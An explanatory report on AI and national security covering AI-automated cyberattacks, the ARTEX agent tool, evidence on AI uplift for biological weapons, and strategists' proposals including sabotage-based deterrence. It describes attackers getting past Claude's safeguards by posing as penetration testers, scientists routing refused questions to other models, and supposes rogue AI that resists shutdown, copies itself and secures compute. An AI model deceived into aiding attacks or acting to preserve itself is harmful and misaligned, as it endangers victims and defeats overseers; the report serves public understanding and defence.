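In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic found that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this as apparently the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets, but notes that the operation's impact is unknown. The percentage indicates how much labour the attackers saved, but it doesn't measure harm, because an AI system can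 do 90 percent of the work in an attack that achieves very little.

Criminals have divided the work in the same way, as in the attack on the Mexican government agencies, and the hacking group that Anthropic banned used its agents to find unknown flaws. Such flaws, called zero-days, have usually been rare and expensive because few people can find them. Using AI to find them removes an expense that has kept many attackers out. In May 2026, Google reported what it considered the first case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the flaw would have let them get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The think tank is particularly concerned about companies that sell spyware, which in 2025 topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of governments. If flaws become cheaper to find,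 existing spyware companies can sell more, new ones can start with less money, and sanctions meant to make the business unprofitable will be less effective.

ARTEX is a different case because anyone could download it. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The user types an aim in ordinary language, and several agents turn it into commands. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and sends its requests to one the user chooses. Attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, saying he had meant it only for authorised testing, but copies and a commercial version are still in circulation.

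The FBI's alert of 13 November described campaigns in at least ten industries. One, against South Korean financial institutions, exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Another went through customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup to reach other organisations. Some news reports said the attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 of these, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this was the number they tried to sign in to. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162, or about 7 percent, that the attackers had actually compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

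Success rates like this seem typical of what AI adds to cyberattacks. The same article cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports CrowdStrike as saying that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, so the number of victims is uncertain. If the lower figure is right, more than nine in ten attempts may have failed, which an attacker can tolerate when each attempt costs almost nothing.

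Attackers can avoid paying for attempts by using a model at someone else's expense. Amazon uses decoy systems to attract and record attackers, and in October and early November these recorded ARTEX agents searching for the keys that companies use to pay for AI services. The attackers paid for the search with stolen keys. Amazon couldn't confirm what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. The scheme still weakens account bans, one of the main remedies for misuse, because the banned account belongs to a victim.

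### The breaches of November 2026

Several governments had computer problems that month, and people quickly blamed AI for all of them. Official statements support this in some cases.

On 19 November, the European Commission confirmed that "an AI generated cyber campaign" had forced it to shut down several applications temporarily. On 30 November, Canada's government said it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks and believed the attackers were using AI-enabled tools. After detecting that activity, officials found a breach in the system that Canadian exporters use to apply for permits. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports both cases and says that Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous AI-driven attacks on their critical infrastructure. Also on 30 November, CISA said it had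 responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators, but it didn't say how many.

Other breaches came to light around the same time, but officials haven't attributed them to AI. The US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and the Czech government took systems offline. Business Today's *CIA and ODNI hit by cyber breach, unclassified data affected* reports an intrusion that exposed unclassified information linked to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It is unclear how the attackers got in.

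In November, flights across the US stopped for a time, and banks and Microsoft services had outages. Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information to suggest that a malicious actor had caused them. Rob Karas, a CISA official, said on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's outages with those of the preceding 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. On the available evidence, a government that had treated the outages as an AI attack would have been responding to an attack that had not happened.

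Even where officials do credit AI, they rarely explain how they know. Investigators may find traces of a particular tool, as the European Union's own response team reportedly did with ARTEX. Such traces show that attackers used AI, but not that they would have failed without it. Measuring AI's contribution would require a comparison with the years before such tools were common. CISA's review of the vulnerabilities of 2024 and 2025, which the training organisation SANS summarises, is meant as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery of flaws became widespread. CISA found that most compromises in those years came from preventable failures in basic security.

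### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Optimists point out that a program contains a limited number of flaws and that its developer can look for them first. The developer has the source code, can search it with an AI system for as long as it likes, and can fix what it finds before the product goes on sale. An attacker who later uses an equally good model finds fewer flaws. AI can also watch a network around the clock and cut off a suspicious machine in seconds. The Atlantic Council cites the security firm SentinelOne, which says its autonomous system identified and contained an attack that used a zero-day.

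Developers of the most capable models try to help defenders by giving them access first. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a version that refuses such requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 8.5 percent of requests get through, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But each failed attempt may make the next one less likely to work, because the model refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

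Attackers can get around restricted release by choosing a different model. The FBI found that most attackers who used ARTEX connected it to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable and cheap and had no noticeable safeguards once the user described the work as penetration testing. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* confirms that ARTEX can also use Claude and GPT models, but attackers mostly didn't use them. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The attacks that are common today don't require the strongest models, so restricting those models mainly delays the more difficult attacks that only they can carry out. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to find and fix flaws.

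The optimistic argument is weakest on this point, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. The developer has to write a patch, and then every customer has to install it. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. If customers take 30 days to install a patch and attackers also need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, most customers are safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, customers are exposed for 29 days, even though the developer has done everything right. Finding more flaws can make this worse, because each one requires another patch. In September, an FBI official said the speed of discovery was already forcing organisations to patch more often, according to CyberScoop.

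Patching faster can also disrupt services. Canada warned that it might have to take public websites offline while it installed security patches, and the US intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, said that upgrades could cause more outages. A hospital or a power company can't restart its systems every time a supplier issues a fix, and some old equipment no longer has a supplier to issue one.

Attackers and defenders also move at different speeds. Attackers adopted ARTEX within about a month of its publication. Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Comparing criminal gangs with a government makes the gap look especially wide, because governments have to go through procurement and avoid disrupting essential services such as the tax system. But most of the advice from agencies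 doesn't depend on new technology. NSA (2026) recommends taking an inventory of the network, patching, and requiring more than a password to sign in. These measures work against both human and AI attackers, and organisations could have taken them years ago.

The effect will probably differ between defenders. Companies such as Google and Microsoft may well end up safer than they were, because they write their own software, can test it with the best models and can update it centrally. A small water company with old control equipment and one overworked technician will probably be worse off for years. The Atlantic Council's proposal to rewrite software in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which rule out whole classes of flaw, would help in the long run, but it will do little for equipment that nobody plans to replace until 2035.

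### When intrusions become a national emergency

A country can suffer thousands of computer break-ins a year without an emergency. Companies lose money, people's data leaks, and insurers pay. More attacks like these would be a serious crime problem, but they wouldn't obviously call for wartime government powers. To warrant those powers, attacks would have to have physical effects or stop an essential service, in many places at once and for longer than people could cope with.

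An attack on France in October 2026 met the first two conditions. Hackers took control of refrigeration units at about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets, and turned up the temperature overnight. Food spoiled and at least 15 fires broke out, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, and one supermarket owner estimated the national cost at tens of millions of euros. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that the French authorities also blamed Iran for attacks on several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. Iran denies responsibility.

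French officials haven't attributed the attack to AI. Experts told Reuters that it looked easy, and the maker of many of the units said that some were obsolete or running outdated software. Large-scale sabotage was therefore possible without AI, at least against equipment this badly protected. AI could let someone without the staff of a military hacking unit carry out such sabotage, or make it possible against somewhat better protected equipment. AISI's "Cooling Tower" result is relevant because it was the first time a model had completed an attack on AISI's simulated industrial network.

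The French attack didn't meet the third condition. Employees threw the food away, and shops could restock. In a later attack on refrigeration at the French blood service, staff noticed the rising temperatures quickly, and TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* reports no serious consequences. It also mentions a British power plant that hackers took offline for several days in August and an attack on more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. Other power plants could replace the lost power, and engineers can usually run a water system by hand for a while. An attack becomes much more dangerous when it also destroys the equipment or the backups, so that reserves of fuel, medicine or clean water run out before repairs are finished.

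Shared suppliers could turn many small risks into one big one. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of losing their computer systems in a given week. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in an average week, and the chance of even 50 failing together is negligible, so patients can go elsewhere. If all 1,000 depend on the same software company, and that company has a 1 percent chance of failing, the average is still ten hospitals a week, but in one week out of 100 all of them fail and patients have nowhere to go. Similarly, in Karas's figures on the US outages, the total hardly changed, but a couple of large failures were enough to alarm the country.

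The ConnectWise case deserves more attention than its 162 known victims might suggest. The attackers used one supplier's customers to try more than 2,250 possible points of entry. ARTEX can work out which organisations trust each other and enter a large company through a smaller, less secure one. An agent that does this quickly could give an attacker access to many essential services before anyone notices the first break-in. The attacker could then wait and disrupt them all on the same day.

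Someone would still have to want to cause a national emergency. Most criminals need their victims to stay in business, and a government that shut off another country's electricity would risk war. These restraints have worked fairly well because the few groups with the skill to cause such an emergency mostly had something to lose. As attacks on this scale require less skill and fewer staff, the restraints will apply to a smaller share of the people who could carry them out.

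## How much do AI systems help people build weapons of mass casualty?

Language models now answer hard virology questions better than most virologists do, and people who worry about AI and weapons tend to cite this finding. Those who don't worry tend to cite the largest public experiment in a real laboratory, in which beginners with the models finished the work no more often than beginners with only the internet. That experiment used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a repeat with the stronger models of 2026.

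### Why biology comes first

A contagious disease can keep killing after the attack ends. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, although nobody had planned it. Living agents also multiply, so an attacker doesn't need a large stock. Much of the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and research, and a small laboratory is hard for outsiders to notice.

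Chemical weapons don't multiply, so to poison more people, an attacker has to make more poison and get it to them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and a production plant, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed little more than a dozen people. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons, which sceptics about bioterrorism often point out.

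Information matters least for nuclear weapons. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, and the hard part is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes an industrial plant that satellites, inspectors and suppliers can notice. AI might save time for a state that already has such a plant, but it can't replace one. A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Detectors can pick up the radiation, and the weapon would probably kill few people, though it could make part of a city unusable.

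Lack of knowledge and skill is a bigger part of what stops people from building biological weapons. Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher, says that laboratories have been able to make dangerous biological material for decades and that expertise has been the real limit, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. He thinks AI is weakening that limit, but says that having the instructions is different from being able to carry them out.

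### Novices and experts

AI could help someone with little training make a weapon that others have made before. It could also help experts make something new, such as a pathogen that resists existing drugs. Evidence for one claim may have almost no bearing on the other. For example, a government can't use a trial with undergraduates to estimate what a state laboratory would gain from the same model.

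There are far more novices than virologists, so even a little help could matter if it reached enough of them. Expert teams are rare, but they already have laboratories and materials. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, says that such teams still need expertise, but AI amplifies what they have. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* relays her view from The Guardian and reports that experts consider AI's help to such teams the more immediate risk. Public debate and most published experiments have nevertheless focused on novices.

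### What instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through experience and find hard to write down or teach. For example, a trained biologist can often see that cells look unhealthy before any measurement confirms it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, argues that making a deadly agent is much harder than following a description. The article adds that working out why a delicate experiment failed is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

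Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers several different things. Some of it is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is muscle memory, and some belongs to a team whose members each know a part. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision and weeks without, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

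They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic skills, so attackers' inexperience is little protection. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022.

This is a good reason not to treat "tacit knowledge" as a single barrier. But if basic skill is so widespread, a shortage of it can't explain why biological attacks are so rare. Either an attack also requires something harder to get, such as expert judgement or materials, or very few people with the skill want to carry one out. In both cases, a chatbot that teaches basic techniques would add less risk than it first seems. The main disagreement is over whether a dangerous project ever needs skills that take years to learn, and nobody can safely test that by attempting one.

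### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came as close as any public study has to answering this question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people from around Boston, who had almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet with all language models blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous requests.

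For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A harmless virus was used in place of a dangerous one. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

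To succeed, participants had to complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). Only two more successes in the language-model group would have reversed the order.

Hong and colleagues had expected much higher completion rates, about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

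To get more out of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range extends from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely. No effect, a ratio of 1, lies well inside the range, though the researchers estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at least a little.

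The trial doesn't support multiplying 1.42 by itself for each step of a project, which would soon produce an alarming number. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The results make a tenfold improvement very unlikely for beginners like these, using those AI models, in eight weeks. They don't rule out a doubling, which would matter to a security planner.

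Participants with AI got further before they failed. They had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. By the end, participants who used the models had a lower opinion of them, while those who didn't had become more convinced that the models would have helped.

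The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. But they couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenges the obvious reading of the trial, that the models supplied the knowledge but participants failed at the hands-on work. SecureBio and RAND researchers went through the participants' chats and notebooks and looked at the DNA task. That task begins with choosing which pieces to use and how to join them, which people can do entirely on a computer.

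The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In the last attempt in each notebook, only 33 people chose the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people finished the task, so the hands-on success rate was 12 out of 29 (41 percent), rather than the 12 out of 56 (21 percent) that the original count implied.

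If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who identified the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. The hands-on work also remained difficult, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

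Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current models. But the finding doesn't measure how much current models would help a novice over eight weeks, because better answers to old questions remove only some of the ways to fail.

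### Experiments without a laboratory

AI's help with biology tasks done on a computer is large and easy to measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Unlike the range for the laboratory result, this one lies well above 1.

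The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. One set was the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI averaged 28 percent, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. The novices therefore got much less out of the models than the models could supply, either because they asked poor questions or couldn't tell which answers to trust.

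Nearly 90 percent of participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This result is worse for the companies than the accuracy scores because they control the safeguards.

The gap between a ratio of about 4 on knowledge tests and 1.4 in the lab is the best available measure of how much the tests overstate practical help. The measure is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, and test scores can rise quickly when they start low. Anthropic, whose models also beat specialists on several of these tests, says that judging AI's contribution takes more than a quiz, and that evaluations should involve real people and closely resemble the threat.

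Safeguards don't help much if people can remove them. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests in which several open-weight models had abilities comparable to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Steph Guerra, who leads this work, stresses that getting information from a model is only one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She also says that nobody has a good way to test the risk across the whole process, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

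### CB-1, CB-2 and High

Companies have to choose safeguards before this evidence is complete. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" (quoted in *CB Threat Models*). CB-2 concerns helping experts with new weapons.

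In spring 2026, Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, which had referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, because a model could make a competent team considerably faster without replacing the best specialist in the field.

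Anthropic's recent models fall between the two thresholds. The company treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and its *Transparency Hub* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same rating and protections. Claude Mythos 5 came closest to CB-2, in June. Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached that threshold, but said that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For a government worried about state programmes, that warning matters more than which threshold the model reached.

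The judgement about CB-2 depends heavily on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and assess what they receive. Unlike a multiple-choice test, this tests the whole plan, including whether the model identifies ideas that won't work. For Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, the experts found weaknesses in the model's strategic judgement and original ideas. But only three of them assessed its help with chemical weapons, which is a thin basis for such a decision even if they were right, and Anthropic disclosed no outside review of the conclusion.

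OpenAI's High rating for biology is roughly equivalent to CB-1. It covers models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company first applied it in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, and said that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. The model's *System card* (2025) says that the company couldn't rule out the level of help that calls for stricter protection, so it released the model with that protection.

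These ratings mean that the company could no longer show that its AI was unable to turn a beginner into a bioterrorist. People often cite them as proof that AI can already do this, which is a stronger claim. Deciding on safeguards this way is still sensible, because unnecessary safeguards mostly inconvenience honest biologists, while missing ones could lead to much greater harm.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

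Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't name their institutions or countries, and it doesn't claim that they meant any harm.

The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for a project at a military research institute to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

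In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Bird flu of this kind has killed roughly half of people with confirmed infections but doesn't spread efficiently between people, so research on its adaptation could help predict a pandemic but could also help start one. The classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models. The company thinks these gave limited help, mostly clerical work with data and study design.

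The classifiers didn't block the other three cases. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. Two researchers in state-supported programmes worked on venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. One asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about which substances were involved. Anthropic hadn't designed its classifiers to block this sort of work, because that would also stop a good deal of medical research.

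Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want its models and will evade its controls to use them, but says the cases don't show an imminent threat. That seems a fair reading. A scan of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check the details, and Anthropic sells the remedy it recommends, access for verified users. Still, the cases fit Lentzos's concern better than the usual picture of a lone amateur, because these people had laboratories, colleagues and funding, and AI saved them time.

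Bad reasons for secrecy are also hard to tell from ordinary ones, because scientists in a country without access to Claude would have to disguise their location even to study a vaccine. The platform's routing of refused questions elsewhere is a stronger warning sign, because its purpose was to get answers that Anthropic had decided not to give.

There is much less evidence about people who do intend harm. In 2025, police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others had used chatbots to ask about a deadly toxin. Digi24 says it is unclear whether the answers helped. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent acting without anyone's instruction has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

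### Models that design biology

Chatbots produce text, while biological design models are trained on biological data and design proteins, DNA sequences or other molecules. These models matter mainly to the claim about experts, because users have to know what to ask for and how to test the result.

In the most striking success so far, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that these viruses infect bacteria, not humans. Such viruses may one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

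The result shows for the first time that a model can write a genome that functions as a whole, but not that a model could write one that spreads among people. A virus that attacks *E. coli* faces a single type of cell in a dish, and researchers can safely make many versions and keep those that work. A human virus has to get past an immune system and pass from one person to another. Nobody can confirm that with a design model alone, so someone would have to run experiments that are slow, dangerous and hard to hide.

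In an older example from chemistry, researchers reversed the aim of a drug-design AI so that it looked for toxicity, and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). The number is less frightening than it sounds, because attackers have always had poisons available and a list of molecules doesn't show which ones anyone could make, store or spread. The same article says that many scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

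The critics' best point about design models is that organizations other than the largest AI companies could own one. The best general-purpose models need vast computing power, so only a few companies can build them, and governments know who those companies are. But according to Hindustan Times, a relatively small model can do advanced design work if its makers refine it on detailed biological data. A rule aimed at the largest AI companies would not cover such a model.

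### From willing people to attacks

Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to start a deadly epidemic and 0.1 percent of them, or one person, can make the weapon. If AI raises that share to 1 percent, ten people can. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small percentage can worry a security planner.

Someone who can make a weapon may still fail to carry out an attack. If 30 percent of capable people obtain the materials and equipment, half of those escape detection, and one in five of the remaining attempts works, then 3 percent of capable people succeed (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03). If the expected number of capable people is 1 without AI and 10 with it, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.03 without AI and 0.3 with it. The chance of at least one success is then about 3 percent without AI and 26 percent with it.

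Sceptics are right that most attempts would fail, but the obstacles reduce both figures by the same proportion, so AI still makes the danger about ten times as great. Whether the increase is anything like tenfold matters more. If AI multiplied the number of capable people by only 2.62, the top of the range for a typical task in the laboratory trial, the chance of a successful attack would be about 7.5 percent. At 1.42 it would be about 4 percent. The trial measured something narrower than the ability to build a weapon, so these percentages are comparisons of scale, not forecasts.

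Defences can offset a large increase if they work at several points. Halving the share of people who get past each of the three obstacles cuts the total by a factor of eight. With ten capable people, the chance of a successful attack would drop from 26 percent to under 4 percent, close to its level without AI. RAND (2026) applies this logic in proposing nine measures, including controls on access to sensitive models, screening of customers who buy biological materials, early warning of outbreaks and ways to trace an attack to its source. RAND expects lone individuals to be easier to stop by cutting off materials and information, and well-funded groups to be easier to deter by raising the cost of an attack and the risk of getting caught.

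The calculation treats each obstacle as fixed, but AI may weaken some of them. A model that helps someone diagnose a failed experiment both lowers the failure rate and increases the number of capable people. Laboratory automation could reduce the need for manual skill. AI could also help defenders recognise an engineered pathogen sooner.

The first number is the hardest to estimate. David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it. Those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will eventually act if killing millions becomes easy. Past attacks can't settle this, because they happened when almost nobody who wanted to kill on that scale could have done it. Guerra adds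 that a model might also motivate someone to cause harm, in which case the 1,000 would grow.

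## How do strategists get from these dangers to state action?

Strategists who want governments to act on advanced AI tend to list similar dangers but ask for very different measures. Some want officials to write contingency plans. Others expect the state to take over AI development, or to sabotage data centres in a rival country. The measures they favour depend largely on which danger they put first, and those who put a rival state first usually ask for the most drastic ones.

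### Which danger, and which powers

RAND asks for the least state action. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million human programmers from the top 1 percent. He listed five problems. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to hit back. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, as some armed forces make better use of it than others. It might help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, or act as an independent player that resists being turned off. Finally, the race to build it might start a war.

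Private misuse and loss of control are only two of these problems, and the rest concern states. In his spoken remarks, Mitre asked officials to learn what the technology can do, look for military uses, and plan for events such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. A government can do most of this under its existing powers, so his argument requires only that AGI be plausible.

Yoshua Bengio gives the most weight to loss of control in his 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group. Because he fears a superintelligent system that tries to preserve itself, he wants governments to oversee the companies building AGI and to reach international agreements that each side can verify. Even rivals have a reason to stop one another from creating such a system if its escape would threaten every country.

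Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put rivalry with China at the centre of *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that automated research could soon turn it into superintelligence, and that even a short lead could then be decisive in a war. He thought American AI labs guarded their work so poorly that China could steal it, and he wanted them to have security that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also worried about loss of control but, unlike Bengio, concluded that a comfortable American lead would give developers time to make the technology safe.

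Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, are more concerned about the speed of change. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that the US Navy began building its newest missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late this century. Planners have to guess what science will make possible over that time, and AI has already proved such guesses wrong. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent to 32 percent. At that rate, predictions would not have matched those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, until the 2070s.

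AI also makes it cheap to try ideas that will probably fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and a million dollars on one promising new approach to breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand approaches for a few hundred dollars. This helps only where a computer can easily check the answer, and all thousand ideas may be bad. But a rival can make the same attempts, so Generous and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos and therefore have an interest in where the money goes, want the national laboratories to use a new computing facility to search for AI-made threats on a large scale.

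They treat a rogue AI as a separate problem, and say that deterrence "might not make sense" against one. Deterrence needs an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. Sanctions and lawsuits may have no effect on software, and even force may achieve little once a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power. They call for close monitoring, an isolated computer for studying rogue AI, and response teams prepared in advance. They also want more secrecy about how defenders detect malicious AI, because models learn these methods from their training data. They expect all of these measures to need legislation.

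Threats could influence a system that protects itself because it has something to lose, so the case against deterrence is less clear-cut than it looks. But it is hard to make a threat believable when nobody can find the system, or when it has so many copies that losing one hardly matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would be hard to deter for a different reason, since many thought they had already failed their task and had little left to lose. Generous and colleagues say an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term. Even so, the possibility is enough to justify response teams and monitoring, which cost little compared with a submarine.

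### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, supports the most aggressive powers. It covers terrorism and loss of control as well as rival states, and recommends controls on advanced chips and continued competition in AI. But its best-known proposal is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is supposed to work like this:

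1. A state watches its rivals' AI projects, through spying or agreed inspections.
2. It sees a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The clearest sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.
3. It concludes that it is in danger whatever happens next. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it may be able to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI may threaten everyone.
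4. It sabotages the project. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if the rival carries on, move up to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and threats against other targets.
5. Every state expects this response, so none makes a bid for dominance, and each has a reason to let others check that it isn't making one.

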